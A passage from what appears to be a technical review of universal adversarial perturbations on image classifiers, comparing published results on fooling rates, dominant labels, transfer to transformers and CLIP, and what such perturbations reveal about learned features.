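A targeted search is more suitable for a question about one class. The score to report is the targeted fooling rate, which is the share of images that get the target label. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) compared an older targeted method with its own on VGG-16. For one class, the older method reached 24.3% and the new one reached 77.4%. Someone using only the older method might have concluded that the class was hard to imitate, when most of the difficulty came from the search.

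The number of images affects both how the perturbation looks and how well it works. Ye, Cheng and Huang fooled ResNet-50 on 93.4% of photographs using only 32 images, which they varied with random rotations and flips. But Park and colleagues found that the shapes in a perturbation targeted at "bird" became clear only with about 64 images or more. They used a ResNet-18 with ten broad classes, so the threshold may differ for other networks or classes, but their result shows that a high fooling rate doesn't guarantee a readable pattern. They also varied the step size, batch size and number of epochs, and found little difference as long as the step size was reasonable and the search ran long enough.

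### Dominant labels

The new labels are very unevenly spread after an untargeted search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each ImageNet class to the label that GoogLeNet gave most of its perturbed images. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in a group pointed to the same label. They called these labels dominant and suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

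The effect is often much stronger with newer methods. Ye, Cheng and Huang measured the share of perturbed images that received the most common new label, and the share that received one of the five most common new labels.

| Network | Most common label | Five most common labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| VGG-16 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 63.8% | 74.1% |
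| DeiT-B (transformer) | 79.3% | 81.1% |

Without a perturbation, each class accounts for about 0.1% of the images. In every network, the most common label among perturbed images was also the label the network assigned to the perturbation alone. An untargeted perturbation for VGG-16 is therefore almost a targeted one, with the target class determined by the search.

There is some evidence that the dominant class has a special place in the network. On VGG-16, the dominant class was "brain coral", and targeted perturbations for it succeeded on 93.7% of images, compared with 73–84% for ten randomly chosen classes. But the dominant class also depends on the search. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) used a loss that makes the network's output for a perturbed image resemble its output for the perturbation alone. Repeating a search always gave the same dominant class, but for VGG-16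 it was "sock". When the search used photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, instead of ImageNet, it became "church". For VGG-19 it was "common iguana" with both collections, although in *FG-UAP* it was "brain coral" for that network too. A dominant label therefore shows one class that the network assigns very easily under these conditions, and other searches may find others.

### Perturbations for chosen classes

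A single perturbation doesn't affect all classes equally. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021), many of the 100 classes of a ResNet-18 kept a high accuracy under one universal perturbation. Computing a separate perturbation from the images of each class lowered accuracy substantially on every class. Such a class-wise perturbation moves images of a class away from their label, which is the opposite of what a class-wise pattern does.

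Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute one without any images. They remove the ReLUs from the network and replace operations that take a maximum with averages, so that every logit becomes a weighted sum of the pixels. If $u_j$ contains the weights for class $j$ among $K$ classes, the perturbation against that class is

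$$v_j = \xi \, \operatorname{sign}\Big( \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \neq j} u_i - u_j \Big)$$

For class A of the four-pixel classifier, this again gives (−ξ, ξ, 0, −ξ). It fooled ImageNet networks on 34–52% of images, compared with 8–10% for random perturbations. That is surprisingly good for such a crude approximation, but the user has to know each image's class to choose the right perturbation.

The average rate for VGG-16 was 46%, but 77 classes were below 20% and 37 were above 80%. A class's rates on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 differed by only 11 percentage points on average, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the classes rather than from one network's weights.

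*CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) introduced class-discriminative perturbations, which mislead the network on a chosen group of classes while having little effect on the others. An analyst could use one as an explanation by targeting all the dog breeds, for example, and checking which other classes' images also change label, even though the search is designed to prevent this. For those classes, the network may use evidence that the search couldn't separate from the evidence for dogs.

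### Transformers and CLIP

Transformers are somewhat harder to fool this way. Ye, Cheng and Huang reached a fooling rate of 83.5% on DeiT-S, a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50, compared with 96.4% on ResNet-50. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks fooled three DeiT transformers on only 13–32% of images, while those computed on the transformers fooled convolutional networks on 22–57%. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) also notes that perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limitations when applied to transformers.

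The lopsidedness could mean that transformers respond to features that convolutional networks also use, but not the other way round. It could also mean that convolutional networks are easier to mislead. The search method also affects how well perturbations transfer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues made perturbations on a ViT-B transformer and raised the average fooling rate on five convolutional networks from 40.5% to 54.6% by changing only the search method.

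Perturbations transfer between CLIP-type encoders in the same pattern. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on convolutional encoders worked poorly on transformer encoders, while those computed on transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. To find a perturbation that works on many encoders, they searched over a pool of them, concentrating at each step on the ones that the current perturbation misled least. They then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool, with the perturbation limited to 12/255. Averaged over eight image collections, a perturbation computed on one encoder removed 48.4% of the original accuracy, and one computed on a pool of 64 removed 75.6%.

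This is good evidence that the encoders share weaknesses, and the perturbations hint at where these come from. Many looked like buildings mixed with meaningless text. When Huang and colleagues used encoders further trained on aerial photographs, the perturbations looked like aerial photographs, even when computed from ImageNet images. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the encoders' training data than on the images used to compute the perturbations.

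The label may have little to do with what a person sees in the pattern. It also depends on the list of classes. One CLIP encoder labeled 99.2% of perturbed CIFAR-100 images "ray" and 87.6% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images "ship". With a list of foods, the most common labels were "cheese plate", "grilled cheese sandwich" and "cheesecake".

Specialised models also share weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), a perturbation computed on UNI2-h, a model for microscope images of tissue, also degraded six other pathology models. We can't tell from transfer alone which features the models share, since unrelated weaknesses in the same direction would have the same effect.

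### Controls for a report

Random noise of the same size shows how many labels would change anyway. The noise must match the perturbation in the norm that the search used. On CaffeNet, random perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000 changed the labels of 10% of images, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation. Shuffling the perturbation's pixels is another useful control, because it destroys the pattern but preserves every value and both norms.

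The fooling rate should be measured on images that the search didn't use. In the original experiments this made little difference. GoogLeNet's rate was 80.8% on the search images and 78.9% on new ones. It matters more when the search set is small. Ye, Cheng and Huang searched on the same 50,000 validation images that they used for scoring. When they searched on only 1,000 images, the rate fell by less than one percentage point on each of six networks, so overfitting can't explain their high rates.

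Several runs with different image orders and starting perturbations show which features of the result are stable. The resulting perturbations should be compared by dominant labels and effect on each class as well as by inner products, because a pattern can shift sideways, which changes the inner product, and otherwise stay much the same. If the aim is to explain the data rather than one set of weights, at least one run should use a second trained network.

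Finally, a report should include the full table of original and resulting labels. A fooling rate of 80% could mean that most images of every class became "brain coral", or that cats became dogs and trucks became ships. These outcomes would lead to quite different conclusions about the network. *Semantic Router* (2025) describes a more complicated case, in which a single perturbation sends inputs with different meanings to different chosen targets. The table should also include images whose label didn't change, since the classes a perturbation doesn't affect can be as informative as the ones it does.

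## What a universal perturbation says about learned features

A universal perturbation that targets "bird" often contains faint bird-like shapes, and researchers disagree about how far it can be treated as a picture of what the network has learned about birds. Some explain universal perturbations by the shape of the network's decision boundaries, and others by features of the target class in the perturbation. Both explanations can be true of the same network, but they support different conclusions about how it classifies ordinary photographs.

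### Boundaries that face the same way

The smallest perturbation $r(x)$ that changes an image's label takes the image to the nearest decision boundary and meets that boundary at a right angle. Its direction, the normal, therefore shows which way the boundary faces near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed $r(x)$ for many ImageNet photographs on CaffeNet, scaled each one to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix:

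$$N = \left[ \frac{r(x_1)}{\lVert r(x_1) \rVert_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\lVert r(x_n) \rVert_2} \right]$$

The singular values of $N$ measure how much of the columns lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the most common one. In the linear four-pixel classifier, the smallest changes for the A image and the B image are (−0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3) and (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1), which lie on a single line, so only one singular value is above zero. If the normals had nothing in common, the singular values would fall slowly. CaffeNet's fell quickly, so its normals lie mostly along a fairly small number of directions.

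To test whether this matters, the researchers drew a random vector from the space spanned by the 100 leading directions and scaled it to an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000. It fooled the classifier on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same norm and 85% for the computed universal perturbation.

A rough calculation shows why limiting the directions helps. By the researchers' figures, a typical image is about 50 units from CaffeNet's nearest boundary. Random noise of norm 2,000, spread over about 150,000 pixel values, has a component of only about $2{,}000/\sqrt{150{,}000} \approx 5$ along the normal to that boundary. A random vector of the same norm, confined to 100 directions that include the normal, has a component of about $2{,}000/\sqrt{100} = 200$. It points away from the boundary half the time, and the chance that it moves the image more than 50 units toward the boundary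 is about 40%. The close match with 38% is partly luck, because real normals lie only partly in this space and each image has many boundaries around it. The search does better than a random draw because it picks the best direction in the space.

Shared normals are only part of the explanation. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that if the boundaries are flat and their normals lie in $m$ directions, a perturbation with a norm of order $\sqrt{m}$ times the distance to the boundary is enough. In deep networks, $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes, so this guarantee is too weak to explain why very small perturbations work in practice.

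They found that curvature explains the rest. Suppose an image is 1 unit from a boundary. If the boundary is flat, a step parallel to it never crosses it. If the boundary is a circle of radius 5 with the image inside, the image is 4 units from the centre, and a sideways step of 3 units in either direction reaches the boundary, since $4^2 + 3^2 = 5^2$. A direction in which the boundaries curve around many images can therefore fool the classifier on most of them, even if it isn't close to the boundaries' normals.

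The researchers looked for such directions in LeNet, a small convolutional network, using 100 CIFAR-10 training images. Random vectors from the most curved directions fooled nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm did with at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the space of normals did worse. Since any vector from the curved space is likely to work, this also explains why the five GoogLeNet perturbations could be nearly perpendicular. (The boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so "curvature" here means how the pieces bend on average over a short distance.)

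### Are these the directions that the network uses to classify?

The geometry explains why one change can cross many boundaries, but not how that change relates to what the network has learned. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue that a network is most vulnerable along the same directions it uses to classify ordinary images.

They found the most curved directions for each class separately and added varying amounts of each to test images. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding faint diamond stripes turned a deer into a frog, and the stripes had much the same effect on other images. The frog logit rose whether the researchers added the pattern or subtracted it, and the curve had nearly the same shape for every image. The logit is therefore approximately a sum of two separate parts,

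$$S_c(x) \approx g(x \cdot d) + h(x_\perp)$$

where $x \cdot d$ is the amount of pattern $d$ in the image and $x_\perp$ is everything else. Because such a direction belongs to a particular class, this also explains the dominant labels. An untargeted search that finds the direction sends most images to its class.

In their most important test, they rebuilt ordinary images from only a few directions per class and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy rose much faster with the most curved directions than with the flattest ones. The most curved directions also contained a large share of gradient saliency maps and of several kinds of adversarial perturbation, including universal ones.

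This is better evidence of reliance than a fooling rate, but it applies to many directions together, so it can't show that any single perturbation matters. The chosen directions may also preserve the visible object. Jetley and colleagues found that an attack restricted to part of the image space needed only a small change if a person could recognise the object in that part, and a large change otherwise. The network may therefore have classified the rebuilt images by ordinary shapes rather than by patterns like the diamond stripes.

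If the same directions serve for classifying and for attacking, a defence that removes some of them should also reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again before giving them to AlexNet. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations made for each original image fooled the network on 41.7% of images instead of 100%, but making them ten times as strong raised the rate to 88.3%. Even then, their norm was about 1.5% of the images' norm.

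### Does the image act as noise?

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, study the perturbation itself instead of the boundaries. They give the network a photograph $a$, a perturbation $b$ and their sum $c = a + b$, then compare the resulting lists of 1,000 logits, $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. Their measure is the Pearson correlation, which for the photograph and the sum is

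$$\rho(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma(L_a)\,\sigma(L_c)}$$

A value of 1 means one list is an exact rising linear function of the other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. If $L_c$ correlates more strongly with $L_b$ than with $L_a$, the perturbation has more influence on the output than the image does. The measure was checked by adding together the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and giving the sums to VGG-19. In 445 pairs, the sum got the same label as one of its two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph was also the one with the higher correlation.

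The main text applies this to one photograph and one target class, "sea lion", on VGG-19. The logits for the photograph plus the universal perturbation correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph alone. *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for three networks, again with one photograph each. In each cell of the table, the first number is the combined image's correlation with the photograph, and the second is its correlation with whatever was added.

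| Added to the photograph | Lorikeet, VGG-19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Image-specific, untargeted | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |
| Image-specific, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |

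The universal perturbations almost completely replaced the photograph's pattern of logits. The image-specific ones left much of it in place but still changed the label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains its own features, with the image acting only as noise, while an image-specific perturbation produces features only in combination with its image.

One very large logit can inflate a Pearson correlation. If the "sea lion" logit is 50 in both lists and the other 999 logits are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is still about 0.38. This effect doesn't explain the untargeted results, where the winning label had a probability of only 6–16% and no single logit stood out by that much. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, a later paper by members of the same group (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021),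 compares activations inside VGG-19 for 100 images rather than single photographs. In the later layers, the similarity between activations for the perturbed image and for the universal perturbation alone was about 0.75, while for image-specific perturbations it stayed near 0.

If images act only as noise to a universal perturbation, unrelated photographs should work just as well for computing one, and they nearly did. On VGG-16, perturbations computed from ImageNet photographs sent an average of 75.0% of test images to the target class, across eight target classes. The average was 75.1% with COCO photographs and 73.4% with photographs of places.

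However, the search can't use just any noise. When Zhang and colleagues computed a "sea lion" perturbation for VGG-19 from plain white images, the network labelled the perturbation itself "sea lion", but only 0.1% of perturbed photographs got that label. When they used random noise instead, no photographs got the label, and the network labelled the perturbation itself "zebra". The content of the photographs also matters when the search uses only a few. On VGG-16, ten ImageNet photographs gave a targeted rate of 66.0% and ten photographs of places gave 0.7%, although the difference disappeared with 1,000 photographs.

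The features also seem to be specific to the network. Zhang and colleagues found that a "sea lion" perturbation for VGG-16 succeeded on 82.9% of images on that network, 13.7% on the closely related VGG-19, and at most 0.03% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. These networks all learned the class from ImageNet, so a perturbation containing the evidence they share for sea lions should have worked better on the others. A pattern can therefore look like a sea lion to a person and be strong evidence for one network but not for another.

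### Tests on bird-shaped perturbations

Park and colleagues tested more directly whether universal perturbations contain recognisable and useful class features, mostly with targeted perturbations for their ten-class ResNet-18.

First, they cut 64 random patches of 80×80 pixels from each perturbation, scaled them to equal strength where their norms differed, and tested each patch alone. The patches that most often produced the target class also looked most like it, such as those containing a bird's head. The researchers judged the resemblance by eye. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, though, the less recognisable patches also contributed. Replacing them with copies of the strongest patch made the perturbation less effective, so the recognisable part doesn't fully explain the perturbation's effect.

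Next, they shifted the perturbations, moving any pixels that left one edge to the opposite edge. After shifts of more than eight pixels, the success rate of image-specific perturbations dropped to 10%, the level of guessing. Universal perturbations still worked to some extent after larger shifts. Park and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A universal perturbation should work on a shifted photograph as well as on the original, and for a network that largely ignores position, shifting the photograph one way is like shifting the perturbation the other way. The shift test therefore provides little independent evidence that the perturbation contains an object.

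The third test measured how much a new network could learn about real images from perturbations. Park and colleagues repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbs each training image towards a random class and relabels it as that class. They made one training set with image-specific perturbations and another with universal ones, kept only images on which the universal perturbation worked, and made the two sets the same size. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on unaltered test images, where guessing gives 10%.

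| Images and size limit | Image-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes, $\ell_2$ limit 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ limit 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations look more like the class than image-specific ones do, but a new network trained on them learns much less about it. For comparison, a ResNet-18 with fixed random features exceeds 30% accuracy when trained on real images. In a separate series, accuracy fell from 74.5% for perturbations computed on one image to 57.1% for two, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Image-specific perturbations of half the size still gave 76.6%, so the drop isn't simply due to each image getting a smaller share of the allowed change.

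Park and colleagues also repeated the stricter version of the experiment, in which every label moves to the next class so that visible evidence can't help. With the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the new network still reached 19.1%, which suggests that the perturbations contain some real non-robust features.

The accuracy may be low partly because of how the experiment works. If every image relabelled "bird" contains nearly the same faint pattern, the new network can learn to detect that pattern without learning anything about how real birds vary. Park and colleagues used more distinct perturbations and found only a marginal improvement, but perturbations for the same class tended to look alike even when they came from different starting points. So 23.2% measures how much a network learned from these perturbations in this experiment, and they may contain more class information.

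The pattern also depends on how the classes are defined. Park and colleagues trained another network to distinguish 60 finer classes, and its perturbations for six kinds of bird differed clearly from one another. One contained the outline of a chicken and another an ostrich's neck.

### Fine detail

Zhang and colleagues attribute the power of universal perturbations mainly to their fine detail, or high frequencies. When they forced perturbations to be smooth, fooling rates dropped considerably. When they removed the low frequencies instead, the perturbation for VGG-19 still fooled the network on 90.1% of images, compared with 94.4% without the filter.

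To find out which frequencies the network responds to in real photographs, they made hybrids that combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People mostly recognise the low-frequency photograph in these hybrids. With one setting of the filter, VGG-19 predicted the label of the high-frequency photograph 20.4% of the time and that of the low-frequency photograph 0.5% of the time. Part of this difference arises because the low frequencies contain little information that the network can use. Accuracy was 10.6% on the low frequencies alone, compared with 31.1% on the high frequencies alone.

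With that setting, "high frequency" means more than about ten cycles across the picture. In a 224-pixel image, that includes any detail repeating every 22 pixels or less, which covers much of what people use to recognise objects. The experiment therefore shows that VGG-19 depends on more than coarse blobs of colour, but not that it depends on detail too fine for people to notice.

Frequency content may explain why some classes resist a perturbation. With "red panda" as the target, the perturbation succeeded on about 40% of images from the most resistant classes and 100% from the least resistant. The resistant classes tended to have fine, repetitive patterns, such as a peacock's feathers, while the vulnerable ones included plain objects like washbasins. The supplement's one example of a failed attack is a photograph of a pineapple, which also has a fine, repetitive texture. As evidence for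 the link with frequency, Zhang and colleagues ranked the 1,000 classes by attack success and by frequency content, and reported a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the rankings. This number means little unless they centred the ranks first, because two unrelated rankings would otherwise score about 0.75.

They conclude that universal perturbations are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. They don't extend this conclusion to perturbations made for a single image, for which Yin and others found in 2019 that low frequencies can also work.

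### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, if the features' directions overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. Let $h$ be the list of numbers in a layer, and let each feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. Reading feature $j$ from the layer then gives

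$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small in ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that real images never contain.

For example, suppose a network computes its logits from two numbers, with the directions (1, 0) for "car", (0.8, 0.6) for "truck", (0, 1) for "horse" and (0, −1) for "ship". The most efficient way to change the prediction from truck to car is to move along the difference between their directions, (0.2, −0.6). This raises the car logit by 0.2 and lowers the truck logit by 0.2. It also lowers the horse logit by 0.6 and raises the ship logit by 0.6, although the attack involves neither class.

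Stevinson and colleagues found side effects of this kind in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They added a narrow layer just before the logits and used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. With two numbers in the narrow layer, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.89, but the network was only 58.7% accurate. With five numbers, the correlation was 0.59 and accuracy was 87.4%. With ten, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16. Interference therefore explains much of the structure of attacks when the layer is very narrow, but less when it is wider. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

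The experiments used perturbations made for single images, so the link to universal ones is an inference. In the simplest network, which is linear, the best perturbation from class $s$ to class $t$ is proportional to $W^\top (w_t - w_s)$, where $W$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions of the two classes. The image doesn't appear in this formula, so the same perturbation is best for every image of the source class. If deep networks behave similarly, a universal perturbation could raise a class score through combinations of features that photographs of that class don't contain.

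### From moving a score to relying on a feature

A high targeted fooling rate on new images shows that adding the perturbation moves the class score on many images, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the same direction to classify ordinary images. For example, the extra term $6(x_3 - 0.5)$ in the four-pixel classifier is zero on every real image. A universal perturbation towards B with a limit of 0.35 lowers this classifier's margin by 2.1 through pixels 1, 2 and 4, as before, and by another 2.1 through pixel 3. Half of the perturbation's effect therefore comes from a pixel that plays no part in classifying real images.

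An analyst can first measure how much real photographs vary along the perturbation $v$. Suppose that adding $v$, with a norm of 2,000, raises the target logit by 20, but photographs typically differ by only 10 units in that direction. If the logit responds roughly in proportion, natural variation along $v$ changes it by about 0.1, too little to affect most labels. Larger variation would be evidence that the classifier relies on this direction only if it also correlated with the class.

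A more direct test removes this variation from real images. With $\hat{v} = v / \lVert v \rVert_2$ and $\bar{x}$ as the average image, the altered image is

$$x' = x - \big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot \hat{v}\big)\,\hat{v}$$

If the network relies on this direction to recognise birds, removing it should reduce accuracy on birds more than removing another direction along which photographs vary equally. If accuracy doesn't fall, a similar direction may have supplied the same evidence, so the analyst should repeat the test with a growing set of perturbations from separate searches. Jetley and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but it measures what the network can do with the chosen directions instead of what it loses without them.

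Removing a fixed pattern of pixels can also miss a feature that appears in different places. If the perturbation contains a faint bird's head, a better test is to cover the heads in real photographs of birds, wherever they appear, and compare the result with covering an equally large part of the body, such as the wings. If covering the heads changes no more "bird" labels than covering the wings, the network responds to a faint head in a perturbation but doesn't rely on heads more than wings to recognise birds.

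## Comparing the methods on one network: shape, texture and background

When a ResNet-50 labels a photograph "tabby cat", it could be responding to the animal's outline, the pattern of its fur or the sofa underneath it. Shape means the arrangement of edges and contours, either across the whole object or within a part such as an ear. Texture means fine detail that repeats across a surface. Class-wise patterns often look like pieces of objects, which suggests that the network relies on shape, but universal perturbations work mainly through fine detail, which suggests that it relies on texture. Grad-CAM can help show whether the network is responding to the sofa, but it can't separate shape from texture, because a cat's outline and its fur fall largely in the same cells of the method's 7×7 grid.

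Zhao and colleagues applied several of these methods to the same two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. They conclude from the patterns that the networks learn abstract shapes along with some texture.

### Patterns and universal perturbations side by side

For each class, they computed a targeted universal perturbation and searched for a pattern covering 5% of the image. They also tried a smoothed version of the search, which adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. The size limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

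| Method | Share of pixels it may change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation, limit 8 | 100% | 0.621 | 0.607 |
| Universal perturbation, limit 16 | 100% | 0.967 | 0.683 |
| Universal perturbation, limit 32 | 100% | 0.982 | 0.944 |
| Pattern | 5% | 0.609 | 0.623 |
| Pattern, light smoothing | 5% | 0.580 | 0.597 |
| Pattern, strong smoothing | 5% | 0.302 | 0.272 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the patterns are about as predictive as perturbations with a limit of 8. But the perturbation rows give plain success rates, and the pattern rows give predictive power, which divides the success rate by the network's accuracy on the class. That accuracy averages only 76% over the 50 ImageNet classes in the comparison. Dividing the perturbations' 0.607 by it gives about 0.80, well above the patterns' 0.623. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy averages 94%, the same step gives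 0.66 against 0.609. (Dividing one average by another only approximates the average of the ratios.)

The two methods also have no common measure of size. Suppose a pasted pixel value typically differs from the one it replaces by 80. The pattern then has the same $\ell_2$ norm as a perturbation that changes every value by $80\sqrt{0.05} \approx 18$. The perturbation closest to it in size by that measure is the one with a limit of 16, which does much better on CIFAR-10. By the number of changed pixels, however, the pattern is 20 times smaller than any of the perturbations. The table therefore can't show which method finds stronger evidence for a class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations also came from the entire test set, so there were no unseen test images to score them on.

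The three pattern rows do share a scale, and comparing them suggests that the patterns aren't purely shapes. Strong smoothing, which joins scattered pixels into solid regions, cut predictive power by more than half. The loss should have been small if that power came mainly from recognisable outlines. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to the removal of predictive "background noise", meaning pixels that don't look like part of any object. Some of it may also have occurred because the smoothing penalty made a good mask harder to find.

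### Pasting the region that Grad-CAM highlights

In another comparison, Zhao and colleagues took one photograph from each of the 50 ImageNet classes, choosing photographs that the network classified with high confidence. They cut out the 10% of each photograph with the highest Grad-CAM values and pasted it onto images of other classes. These cutouts had low predictive power, whereas class-wise patterns of the same size averaged 0.936. They infer that a map of one image may be a poor guide to what the network has learned about a class, but add that the comparison isn't quite fair, since Grad-CAM explains single images.

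The way ResNet-50 computes a logit makes the comparison even less fair. Apart from a constant, the logit is an average over 49 cells, and 10% of the image covers about five of them. Suppose the pasted piece of a dog contributes 60 to the dog logit in each of five cells, while a truck contributes 30 to the truck logit in each of 20 others. The averages are 300/49 ≈ 6 for "dog" and 600/49 ≈ 12 for "truck", so the label stays "truck" even though each dog cell contributes twice as much as each truck cell. A pattern search can spread its pixels over all 49 cells, and it optimizes them specifically to outweigh other objects.

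The experiment shows that the most salient part of a photograph usually can't override another object when pasted into another photograph, though it may still have been decisive in its own. Pasting a random 10% block from the same photograph would be a useful control, because it would show whether the salient region works better than other regions.

Zhao and colleagues also pasted the pattern for "tench", a freshwater fish, onto several images and computed Grad-CAM maps of the results. The bright areas moved to the parts of the pattern with clear shapes. They take this to confirm that the pattern carries consistent information about the class, but the shift mostly repeats the finding that the pattern works. A Grad-CAM map at ResNet-50's last layer shows each cell's contribution to the logit, so if pasting the pattern raises the tench logit, the map must brighten somewhere in the cells that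 the pattern affects. The shift adds only that the recognisable pieces seem to contribute most, and this is based on looking at examples for a single class.

### Are perturbations "unlearned" and patterns "learned"?

Universal perturbations and patterns both raise the probability of the target class on images from other classes, and the two methods differ only in what they may change. Zhao and colleagues say the results look different because universal perturbations explore the "unlearned" space of a network, where it is vulnerable, while patterns reveal what it has learned well, but the optimisation gives no reason to draw this distinction.

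Their main evidence is an experiment in which the search could also alter the canvas. The search began with a photograph of the target class, alternated between five steps on the mask and five on the canvas's pixel values, and kept 5% of the pixels at the end. On CIFAR-10, the results still contained parts of objects, such as a deer's antlers. On ImageNet, they contained nothing recognisable, and most of the selected pixels lay in the four corners of the image. The table gives the predictive power for the six classes compared.

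| Canvas | Airplane | Deer | Frog | Tabby cat | Analog clock | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.745 | 0.698 | 0.383 | 0.547 | 0.711 | 1.000 |
| Learned | 0.760 | 0.659 | 0.515 | 0.164 | 0.667 | 0.816 |

The first three classes are from CIFAR-10 and the others from ImageNet. The learned canvas did worse on all three ImageNet classes, which in principle can't happen, because the search can always leave the canvas unchanged. Either the search stopped at a poor solution or trimming the mask to 5% removed what made the solution work. Zhao and colleagues mention the trimming as one reason for the low scores. They describe the corners as the most under-learned regions, where the search can most easily reduce the loss, but if that were right, the learned canvas should have done better on ImageNet. The corner pixels may therefore reflect how the search behaves more than what the network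 has learned.

Carter and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from pixels in similar places. Their sufficient subsets for ImageNet photographs clustered along the borders, and they regard such subsets as real statistical signals in the data. An Inception v3 trained on 10% of each image's pixels, selected by their method, reached 71.4% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. The choice of pixels may have inflated this figure, as with CIFAR-10. Even so, the fact that pixels lie near the edge doesn't show that a network learned nothing from them.

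Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, hold that universal perturbations themselves contain dominant features of a class. Settling the dispute requires a definition of "learned" that doesn't depend on the method. One possible definition counts a feature as learned from the data if separately trained networks also respond to it. Park and colleagues computed universal and image-specific perturbations on one ResNet-18, then applied them to a VGG-16 and to a second ResNet-18 with different starting weights. The universal perturbations transferred less well than the image-specific ones for every class.

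This partly supports Zhao and colleagues. So does the low accuracy (23.2%) of new networks that Park and colleagues trained on universal perturbations. Computing each perturbation from images of a single class raised that accuracy only to 23.9%, and using a single narrower subclass raised it only to 27.1%. But all three figures are above the 10% expected from guessing, and the comparison is with image-specific perturbations, which are also adversarial. Supporting the claim about patterns would require showing that patterns do better on the same tests.

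By another definition, a network has learned a feature if removing that feature from real images lowers the network's accuracy. This is closer to what people usually mean by "the network recognises cats by their fur", and it is the one that controlled experiments on shape, texture and background can test.

### Patterns from robust and non-robust data

Zhao and colleagues also compared 10% patterns from four ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10. Two learned from the ordinary images, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The other two had standard training on separate sets of altered images made by Ilyas and colleagues, one set keeping only robust features and the other only non-robust ones.

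The patterns from non-robust data looked mostly like noise. Those from the adversarially trained network had clear, simplified shapes with connected regions and little noise. Training on robust data also reduced the noise, for example around airplanes, but parts of some objects disappeared, including the whole body of the deer.

The network trained on non-robust data bears on the dispute about unlearned space. Its training images were supposed to offer only non-robust features, so its noisy patterns presumably reflect what it learned. If so, a noisy appearance is not evidence that a pattern comes from unlearned space. The clean patterns show only what is sufficient for classification, so they do not prove that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape. The comparison also relies on judging the examples by eye.

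### Cats with elephant skin

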